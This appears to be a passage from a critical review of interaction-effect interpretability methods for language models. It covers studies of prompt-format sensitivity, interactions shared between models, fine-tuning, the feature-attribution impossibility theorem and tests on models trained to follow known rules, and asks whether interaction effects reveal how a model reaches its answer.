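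A low interaction order can also be the right one. Chen and colleagues chose simple, uncontroversial cases. If the text says that two men "robbed" Andy, that word is almost enough to decide the case, and its effect of 1.62 was the largest in the list. Names are part of the background, so "bit" can have a first-order effect even if the model uses information about who did the biting. Masking never changes word order, so it can't show whether the model treats the text as a bag of words. Shuffling the words would test this more directly.

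### How much the format of a question matters

Qin and colleagues studied prompt sensitivity, the tendency of models to respond differently to changes in a prompt that don't affect its meaning. They used multiple-choice questions from ARC, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Each question appeared in five formats that differed in details such as capitalization and separators. For each of 50 open models, they compared the interactions under every pair of formats.

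In one example, a model had to choose which of four animals does NOT lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but switched to chickens when "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" on the score of the correct answer barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", the combination one would expect to produce the correct answer, dropped from 0.52 to −0.06.

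Qin and colleagues sorted the salient interactions into three groups. Here are the results for questions where the change of format changed the answer:

| What happened to the interaction effect | Share of salient interactions |
|---|---|
| It changed sign | about 50% |
| It kept its sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half | 42.6% to 47.4% |
| It kept its sign and a similar size | 2.7% to 6.8% |

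When the answer stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still belonged to one of the two unstable groups. In the individual examples that Qin and colleagues plot, these groups contained 60% to 80% of the interactions. They see this as instability that comparing answers would miss.

We would expect the figure of 50% if the effects under the two formats were unrelated, since two random signs differ half the time. But some of this instability may come from the extraction rather than the models, since two extractions from the *same* BERT scores gave lists that overlapped barely more than random ones. Only instability beyond that found between repeated extractions would be due to the change of format.

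To compare models, Qin and colleagues averaged the relative change in the effects:

sensitivity = average of |I₁(S) − I₂(S)| / [(|I₁(S)| + |I₂(S)|) / 2],

where I₁ and I₂ are the effects under two formats, rescaled so that the largest absolute effect is 1. The average covers every interaction that is salient under at least one format. An unchanged effect contributes 0, and an effect that doubles contributes 0.67. Any change of sign contributes 2, the maximum, however small the effects are. An effect that goes from 0.11, just above the threshold, to −0.01 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to −1. Small effects are numerous, so they probably account for much of the average.

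The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with lower scores gave the same answer across formats more often.

No family of models was consistently the most stable, but four factors reduced sensitivity:

- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all instruct and chat models had lower scores than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models had lower scores.
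- **Dense design.** Dense models use all their parameters for every token, and had lower scores than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The difference remained when the number of parameters in use was similar. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new format may send the text through different sub-networks.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Adding one solved example usually lowered the score a great deal, and further examples lowered it less.

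High-order interactions were the most sensitive, and none of the four factors made them much more stable. The factors mainly improved low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they used open-ended tasks and when they paraphrased or reordered the instructions.

The study's strength is its comparison of 50 models. Its use of mask tokens is probably its weakest point, because if a model responds erratically to such a token, its interactions will look unstable whatever the format. Larger and fine-tuned models may just handle unusual input better, which isn't quite the same as being robust to formatting.

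### Interactions that two models share

Lou and colleagues asked whether models with different designs and training data learn the same interactions. They call an interaction *shared* by two models if it is salient and has the same sign in both, even if its size differs. They studied 16 models, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA and older models such as BERT and Falcon.

Both models in a pair have to be scored on the same target token. Lou and colleagues ranked all tokens by each model's prediction, added the two ranks and took the token with the lowest sum. This is a sensible way to get a common target, but it favors tokens that both models rank highly. The results don't cover prompts on which the models would give different answers.

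For each prompt, the two models' lists of 80 interactions had 2 to 22 in common, or at most about 28%. Two random lists of 80 from the 2,048 possible interactions would have about three sets in common, and about half of those would agree in sign. The lower end of the range is no better than chance, but 22 is far above it.

The shared interactions had larger effects on average, involved fewer phrases and were mostly positive. The others more often involved many phrases, and their positive and negative effects largely canceled. Lou and colleagues infer that shared interactions are more reliable and that the rest behave like noise.

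Two models are more likely to share low-order interactions by chance, which explains part of the difference in order. Ten phrases give only ten single phrases but 252 sets of five. If each model had five salient effects at each of these two orders, all placed at random, the models would share 2.5 single phrases on average but only 0.1 sets of five. The finding needs a comparison with random lists that have the same number of interactions at each order.

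Lou and colleagues also calculated how much of a model's score comes from the shared interactions. Let A be the sum of the shared effects and B the sum of the others. Their measure is

κ = |A| / (|A| + |B|),

averaged over prompts and over the two models. Among the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B, κ was between 61% and 77%. Lou and colleagues describe this as more than two-thirds of the score, which isn't true of the lower end. BERT, RoBERTa and Falcon-7B had lower values.

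Very different lists can still have a high κ, because κ uses the sum of the unshared effects, in which positive and negative effects cancel. For example, if the shared effects sum to 3 and the unshared effects are +40 and −39, κ is 75%, although the shared effects make up less than 4% of the total strength.

The same caution applies to the conclusion that advanced models converge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, one of the advanced models, is a LLaMA model with further training, which helps explain its similarity to LLaMA3-8B. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so they differ from the others in more than quality. The similarities between Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA are more interesting, though these models probably learned from much of the same web text. Lou and colleagues used only 20 prompts from each of two collections and compared selected pairs of models.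 They call the work preliminary and acknowledge that it covers neither long answers nor the largest models.

### What fine-tuning removes

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Some researchers consider it essential, while others suggest that models may overfit to the examples, which limits how well they generalize and can even make them perform worse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tries to explain the disagreement by tracking interactions during training. The researchers fine-tuned seven combinations of model and data set, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were recognizing emotions, legal reasoning and following general instructions.

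They compared the salient interactions after t training steps with those before training:

- *Removed* interactions were salient before training but are not salient after step t.
- *Preserved* interactions were salient before training and have remained so ever since.
- *Newly emerged* interactions are all the others that are salient after step t.

They found that training had two stages. In the first, which lasted about 1,000 steps or less, the model lost most of the interactions it would ever lose and gained few new ones. In the second, it lost hardly any more but gained many. The gap between training loss and test loss also widened in this stage, a standard sign of overfitting.

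The removed interactions were mostly of high order. Their positive and negative effects canceled almost completely, and almost none also appeared in a comparison model with a different design. The many interactions that appeared late in fine-tuning had similar features. The preserved interactions were mostly of low order and canceled less, and in most cases more than half of their strength came from interactions shared with the comparison model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, rarely teaches reliable new patterns, and should stop early.

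The definitions exaggerate the turnover somewhat. An interaction that falls below the threshold once and then returns can never count as preserved again. It counts as newly emerged, even though the model had it from the start. An interaction close to the threshold may drop out and return repeatedly. The list of preserved interactions can only shrink, and checking more often makes it shorter.

The researchers also tested whether the preserved interactions are the main basis of the model's predictions. They added up the effects in each group, converted the sum from log-odds into a probability, and compared the losses on test data. The preserved interactions had a lower loss than the removed ones or those that appeared late. This result follows almost directly from the cancellation, so the test adds little to the cancellation figures. If a group's effects sum to zero, the log-odds are zero and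 the correct token gets a probability of 0.5, so any group with a clearly positive sum has a lower loss.

The link with overfitting is suggestive, but many quantities rise during training and are therefore correlated whether or not one causes another. A more convincing test would use the interactions to decide when to stop training, then show that the resulting model performs better than one trained the usual way, until the test loss stops improving.

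The main limitation is that all the models were instruct or chat versions, which had already gone through the extensive fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The study therefore shows what happens when such a model is trained further on a narrower set of examples, and it can't show that fine-tuning in general teaches little. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might change the interactions differently.

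### High order, cancellation and noise

The studies of formats, pairs of models and fine-tuning found that high-order interactions are less stable or less widely shared than low-order ones. The legal study found strong cancellation, and the studies of shared interactions and fine-tuning found it mainly among interactions that models don't share or don't keep. The researchers generally interpret these interactions as learned noise patterns.

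A simpler possibility is that many of these interactions are not patterns at all. Suppose each of the 1,024 scores for a ten-phrase prompt contains an independent random part with a typical size of 0.1. The model's response to a half-masked text that nobody would write may well vary in ways that have little to do with the content, even though running the model twice on the same input normally gives the same score.

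The alternating sum turns these small irregularities into AND effects with three properties:

- They are mostly of high order, because the random part of an effect grows with its order. Orders one to three contain less than 7% of the total strength.
- They cancel. Their absolute values add up to more than 500, but by universal matching their sum is only the difference between the random parts of two scores, those of the full and the fully masked prompt. That is about 0.1.
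- They don't reappear elsewhere. A different model, a different format or a few hundred training steps would produce different irregularities, and so a different list.

The studies attribute these same features to noise patterns. The extraction procedure reduces such effects by allowing small deviations from the measured scores and by dividing the scores between AND and OR effects, so the total of 500 is an upper figure, not a forecast. Still, the formula alone would make high-order effects look unstable, canceling and specific to one model, even if the model had learned no such effects. It would also explain why none of the four factors in the study of formats had much effect on high-order interactions.

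Irregular scores would not produce the strong low-order effects that LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models have in common. They also don't easily explain why the number of salient interactions fell in the first stage of fine-tuning. If training had only reshuffled the irregularities, new interactions should have appeared as fast as old ones vanished. The drop suggests that the model's scores on masked prompts became more regular, and it seems to me the most informative of the four results.

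The legal study points the same way. Low-order interactions had most of the strength there, so irregular scores can't have dominated those lists.

### One method and one circle of authors

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-wrote the studies on legal judgments, shared interactions and fine-tuning. The study of formats comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, wrote the 2024 paper on the sparsity theorem with Zhang and others. One co-author of the shared interactions study also lists SymtrustAI.com as an affiliation, and the fine-tuning paper cites that company's diagnostic platform as an industrial application of the method.

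All four studies take the log-odds of a fixed answer, divide the scores between AND and OR effects in the same way, and keep the effects above a threshold. They differ mainly in masking, since Qin and colleagues used mask tokens and the other three studies used baseline vectors. Any flaw in the shared method would affect all four studies, though this is no reason to distrust the measurements.

The studies also take their criteria for noise from one another. The fine-tuning paper calls removed interactions noise because they are of high order, cancel out and don't appear in a second model. Lou and colleagues use high order and cancellation to argue that unshared interactions are noise. Both cite earlier work, much of it from the same group, for the view that these features indicate unreliable patterns. If irregular scores produce all three features, finding them together doesn't confirm that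 any of them identifies an unreliable pattern.

Kang, Butler and their co-authors are a separate group. Their results on SPEX and ProxySPEX support the claim that a fairly small number of interactions can predict much of a model's behavior on masked prompts. They didn't test whether high-order interactions are less reliable, whether models converge, or what fine-tuning removes.

A small independent replication could largely settle whether the instability of high-order interactions comes from the model or from the arithmetic. It could use AND effects alone, which would avoid the instability of the extraction, and compare each result with lists computed from artificially perturbed scores. If high-order interactions were still less stable than the perturbations predict, the instability would come from the model.

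## Does an interaction effect show how the model reaches its answer?

Zhang and his co-authors call interactions "inference patterns", which implies that the model uses them to reach its answer. When "with a shovel" has an effect of +0.93 on SaulLM's score for assault, they take this to mean that SaulLM based its judgment partly on that phrase. They argue from three premises: the interaction effects reproduce the model's score on every masked prompt, a short list of them nearly does so too, and much of that list recurs in other models. They conclude that the model uses the listed interactions.

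The papers differ in how firmly they make this claim. Lou and colleagues write that evidence and theory "guarantee" it. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* states that universal matching "partially guarantees that we can roughly consider" each interaction a pattern the model uses. Li and Zhang are the most careful, finding it "still hard to say that the interaction concept is an essential explanation" after a long series of experiments.

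A model can "use" a set of phrases in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, keeping the phrases together changes the model's score in a way that the smaller sets don't account for. Every nonzero interaction effect meets this standard by definition. The dispute is over the strong sense, in which something inside the model detects the set and adds its effect to the score.

### Same scores, different computation

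Universal matching holds even for a lookup table. Suppose a program stores a language model's 1,024 scores for a ten-phrase prompt, one for each choice of phrases to mask, and returns the right score for each masked version. The program has exactly the same interaction effects as the model, but it draws no inferences.

Programs can reach an answer in different ways and still have the same interaction effects. In the question about the film director's birthplace, suppose the correct answer is Turin, and each of three programs scores 1 for "Turin" if it has both articles and 0 otherwise. The first might find the director's name in the film article and look it up in the biography. The second might get a name and birthplace from the biography, then check whether the film article names that person. The third might answer "Turin" whenever it receives two articles, whatever they contain. All three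 have an effect of 1 for the pair and 0 for each article. Changing the birthplace in the biography would distinguish the third program from the other two, but masking articles would not.

The first two programs could agree on every possible input and still work differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small systems that compute the same function. One is a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, and the other is a chain in which they only move forward. Because the systems give the same output for every input, comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Recording one unit inside the recurrent network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. Interaction effects are sums and differences of outputs, so they are identical for the two systems and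 cannot identify the mechanism.

Recordings from inside a network can rule out some explanations that its outputs never could, but they may not identify a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits, meaning parts of a network, can each reproduce the same behavior. A single circuit can also have several interpretations, and several algorithms can fit the same network. Defenders of interactions can point to this shared limitation, but it is a weak defense because interactions are computed from outputs alone.

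A better reply gives up the claim that an interaction effect shows how the model reaches its answer. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as an answer to the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" They leave how the model computes with those inputs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. For many purposes, the first question is the one that matters. If a model's judgment of Andy depends on Bob's shovel, Andy has grounds for complaint whichever layer is responsible, and knowing the mechanism may not help him. Sanchez and Yu discuss a method that traces a model's reading of pathology reports to a circuit, in this case a group of attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. They point out that such a circuit describes the flow of computation, not the clinical reasons for a score.

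Effects also rule out some accounts of the mechanism, even though they can't identify it. If two phrases have a joint effect on the log-odds, no correct account of the model can give each phrase a fixed, separate contribution to them. An account of SaulLM in which "with a shovel" could not influence "Assault" would also be wrong, at least for the masked prompts.

### A short list without any detectors

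The length of the list depends partly on the mask, the division between AND and OR effects, and the threshold. Even if everyone agreed on those choices, would a short list show that the model contains a detector for each listed set?

Suppose a program counts the phrases left in the prompt and squares the count. One phrase scores 1, two score 4 and three score 9. Each single phrase has an effect of 1, each pair has an effect of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and each trio has an effect of 9 − 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 0. All larger sets also have an effect of zero. With ten phrases, only the 10 single phrases and 45 pairs have nonzero effects, out of 1,023 nonempty sets. This list of effects is sparse and low-order by the usual standards, and it reproduces every score exactly, but the program has no component for any pair.

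The reverse happens with parity. Every nonempty set of phrases has an AND effect, although a program can compute parity just by flipping one bit for each phrase it finds. The length of the list of effects depends on which function the program computes, and very different programs can compute the same function.

Zhang and his co-authors could reply that an arbitrary function has no short list of interactions, so finding one reveals something about the model. That is correct and a substantial result, but it concerns the regularity of the model's scores. The legal researchers write that a few interactions "faithfully mimicked" the model's logic, which fits this reading well, because a good mimic gives the same outputs but may produce them in another way.

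### Lists that recur

Li and Zhang saw that matching and sparsity were not enough to show that interactions are real concepts, so they added three tests. They reasoned that if they were, the same sets should recur on different inputs and in different networks, and each set should push the classification in a consistent direction. They ran the tests on fairly small networks that classified tables, images and three-dimensional shapes.

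- **Different inputs.** A collection of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions on an input from the same category.
- **Different networks.** Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient sets were also salient in another network trained for the same task. The share was highest for the strongest interactions. For random lists of the same length, it was usually below 5%.
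- **Direction.** When a set was salient on several inputs, its effect had the same sign on more than 80% of them, on average.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts whichever sign is more common, so it can't fall below 50%. For a set that is salient on only three inputs, the measure would average 75% even if the signs were random.

Li and Zhang also looked for cases where the tests should fail, which makes their study much more convincing. They trained networks to predict a person's indoor location from wifi signal strength, and gave some training examples random labels. As the share of random labels rose, fewer sets recurred across inputs and the signs of their effects became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had a similar effect. Universal matching still held exactly for these networks, so the formula alone does not guarantee recurrence.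 Recurrence seems to depend on whether a network has learned general regularities or memorized its examples.

Not all of this applies to language. The third column of a table means the same thing in every row, and every motorbike has a back wheel, but the fourth word of a sentence can be anything. Comparing effects across inputs therefore requires prompts built from a common template. Lou and colleagues compared models on the same prompt, which is easier.

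Models may share interactions because they learned from much of the same text, or because they respond in similar ways to the same kind of masking. A more basic reason is that two models with similar scores must have similar low-order effects, though their high-order effects can differ, because the alternating sum magnifies small score differences mainly at high orders. Lou and colleagues found much the same pattern and take it as evidence that the models have similar internal inference patterns. But the recurrent network and the forward chain would share all their interactions although they work differently.

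If Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA models all respond to the same combination of words, the combination probably matters for predicting the text and isn't a quirk of one model's training. This gives some grounds for trusting shared effects more than others. But the models may still get from the words to the answer in different ways. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms behind the consistency "remain open".

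Researchers could compare models' internal representations to test whether models that share interactions also share computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks have equivalent interpretations without first interpreting either of them. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the networks that implement them are equivalent. Researchers could apply this test to pairs of models with many shared interactions and to pairs with few, then compare the results.

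### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that concerns a model's behavior, not its internals. The paper considers someone who has attribution scores for one input and wants to know how the model would respond if a feature changed a little, for example whether a higher credit score would improve a loan applicant's chances.

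The theorem covers scores with two properties. They are *complete* if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. They are *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. Shapley values have both properties when masking uses the marginal average.

Suppose the user must decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the *specificity* be the probability of answering "rises" when that is true, and the *sensitivity* the probability of answering "falls" when that is true, each for the worst possible model. The theorem is

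specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives one half for both, which already reaches this limit. The scores therefore can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

For example, suppose a model f has one feature, whose value is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). If two such models both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, the feature scores +2 in both. But near the input, increasing the feature may raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A user who concludes from the score that increasing the feature would raise the output is then right about the first model and wrong about the second. The general proof uses the same idea. It changes a model's outputs far from the input to give the feature any desired score, while leaving the model's behavior near the input unchanged. This requires features with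 more than a few possible values and models flexible enough to be changed in this way, as neural networks are.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

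For questions about small changes to a feature, the theorem also applies to interaction effects. Its proof constructs two models that only add up separate functions of their features, so they have no interactions. Their first-order effects equal their attribution scores, which are the same for both models, and all their other effects are zero. Even the complete list of interaction effects therefore doesn't help a user tell the two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem to groups of features, but that version covers changes to several features at once and still relies on single-feature scores.

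Masking is different, because a phrase is either kept or masked. The complete list of interactions gives the exact score of every masked prompt, so we can use it to work out the effect of any masking, and the theorem does not apply. The difficulty returns when we replace one word with another. Two models can give the same scores to all eight masked versions of "never", "fails" and "impress", and still give completely different scores to "rarely fails to impress". In the trolley puzzle, the interactions identified the words whose replacement with synonyms fixed GPT-4o mini's answer, but the mathematics did not guarantee that they would.

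Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too fast. For text, a few runs may be enough. Swapping "judge" for "volunteer" revealed SaulLM's bias in one extra run. Interactions can help decide which swaps are worth trying.

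### Models with planted rules

Another way to test interactions is to use models that follow a known rule. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) generated strings of symbols from simple grammars and slightly corrupted some of them. They trained small networks to tell the correct strings from the corrupted ones. In one of the languages, the first two symbols are identical and the rest are random. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings, which Jumelet and Zuidema take as strong evidence that the networks had learned the rules.

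An interaction method that works should give a high score to any pair of symbols linked by a rule. For each linked symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and recorded where its partner ranked, on a scale where random scores average about 0.5. Some methods recovered the rules, but only when combined with certain ways of masking, and the results varied widely.

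A calculation for the language with two identical symbols shows how this can happen. Suppose a network scores a string 1 if its first two symbols match and 0 otherwise. If we mask both symbols with the same placeholder, and the network treats the placeholder as an ordinary symbol, they still match. A method that masks the pair and records the drop in the score will then find nothing. The alternating sum does find the pair, because masking only one of the symbols breaks the match:

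I(pair) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

But it also gives each symbol an effect of −1, which doesn't fit the rule. If we instead average over replacements from an alphabet of ten symbols, a string with one or both symbols masked matches a tenth of the time. The pair's effect is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the single symbols have no effect, as we would want.

Jumelet and Zuidema report results for LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time, and observed similar results for transformers. They explain that their methods treat the network as a black box, so its design matters little. This similarity is reassuring if the aim is to recover the rule. But the methods also gave much the same answer for two designs that process a string very differently, as we would expect from the argument from identical outputs.

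They also tried the methods on a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, and found that success on the artificial languages may not predict success on real ones. They call this the *Attribution Generalisation problem*. Their experiments covered only pairs, so they did not test the high-order effects that Zhang's group relies on. Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), describes text that falls between artificial and natural language, generated from a very large grammar derived from a natural corpus. Models trained on such text would make a harder and more relevant test, because researchers would know every rule behind it.

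Li and Zhang planted a different kind of rule by altering a set of bird pictures so that all the birds were blue and all the backgrounds red. A network could then tell birds from backgrounds by color alone. Larger sets of image patches usually held a smaller share of the interaction strength in networks trained on the altered pictures than in networks trained on the originals. The effects changed in the direction expected from the planted shortcut, but this tests only their overall distribution, not any particular interaction.

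### Connecting phrases to parts of the network

Supporting the strong claim requires comparing interaction effects with what happens inside the network. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules about an attention layer's inputs to approximate what the layer computes, and such rules could serve for this comparison. One rule might raise the score of "English" when the name of a Canadian city comes before "speaks", while another makes an exception for Montreal. If these rules govern the output, "Toronto" and "speaks" should have a positive joint effect on the score of "English", and "Montreal" and "speaks" a much smaller or negative one. Researchers could make such predictions for many prompts, then mask the words and compute the effects. If the effects matched the predictions, the match would link particular effects to particular parts of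 the model.

Butler and colleagues measured interactions between a network's internal parts. They masked attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting their outputs to zero, and used the model's accuracy on US history questions as the score. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep in the early, middle or late layers. The resulting models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned using the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

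This experiment intervenes inside the network, so it could in principle distinguish two networks with identical outputs. It shows which heads work together on a task, but not which heads process a combination such as "never fails". A next experiment could mask both phrases and heads. The interaction effect of "never", "fails" and one head equals the interaction effect of the two words with the head working minus their interaction effect with the head switched off. A large value would show that the interaction between the words depends on that head.

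### How SPEX scores on a scale of evidence

Sanchez and Yu grade interpretation methods on five tiers, each requiring stronger outside evidence than the one before. The table compares their grades for SPEX with those for iterative random forests (iRF), a method for finding interactions in biological data.

| What the tier requires | SPEX | iRF |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate model, a faithful description of it, and relevance to the task | Partial | Robust |
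| Efficient checking against independent expertise | Partial | Partial |
| The same meaning for different readers | Unaddressed | Robust |
| Success on many data sets and tasks | Partial | Partial |
| New predictions that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed | Robust |

The high grades for iRF are expected, since Yu helped develop it and its history inspired the scale. But the criticisms of SPEX are specific. Researchers have tested it on only a few data sets, and Sanchez and Yu find that it does not show how to improve a model's reasoning.

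Their grade on the first tier may be generous. They define a faithful description as one that reflects the system's internal decision-making logic. Their evidence that SPEX provides one is that it predicts the scores of masked prompts better than single-feature methods do. This infers the internal logic from a good fit to the outputs, and whether that inference is valid is the question in dispute. The inference is much safer for iRF, which counts two features as interacting when they lie on the same path through a decision tree, so the researcher can see the interaction in the model's structure.

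On the last tier, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that iRF had identified as possible contributors to a heart disease. The equivalent for a language model would be to predict the results of edits to ordinary, unmasked text. The trolley puzzle came close, but Sanchez and Yu consider only the use of SPEX on HotpotQA, and one repaired prompt would hardly have earned a high grade. A proper test would use many prompts, with the edits chosen in advance. It would include edits to groups of words with effects near zero, where the answer should stay the same, and would compare the predictions with those from single-word scores. Each edit needs only one new run of the model, so the test would take far less computation than finding the interactions did.
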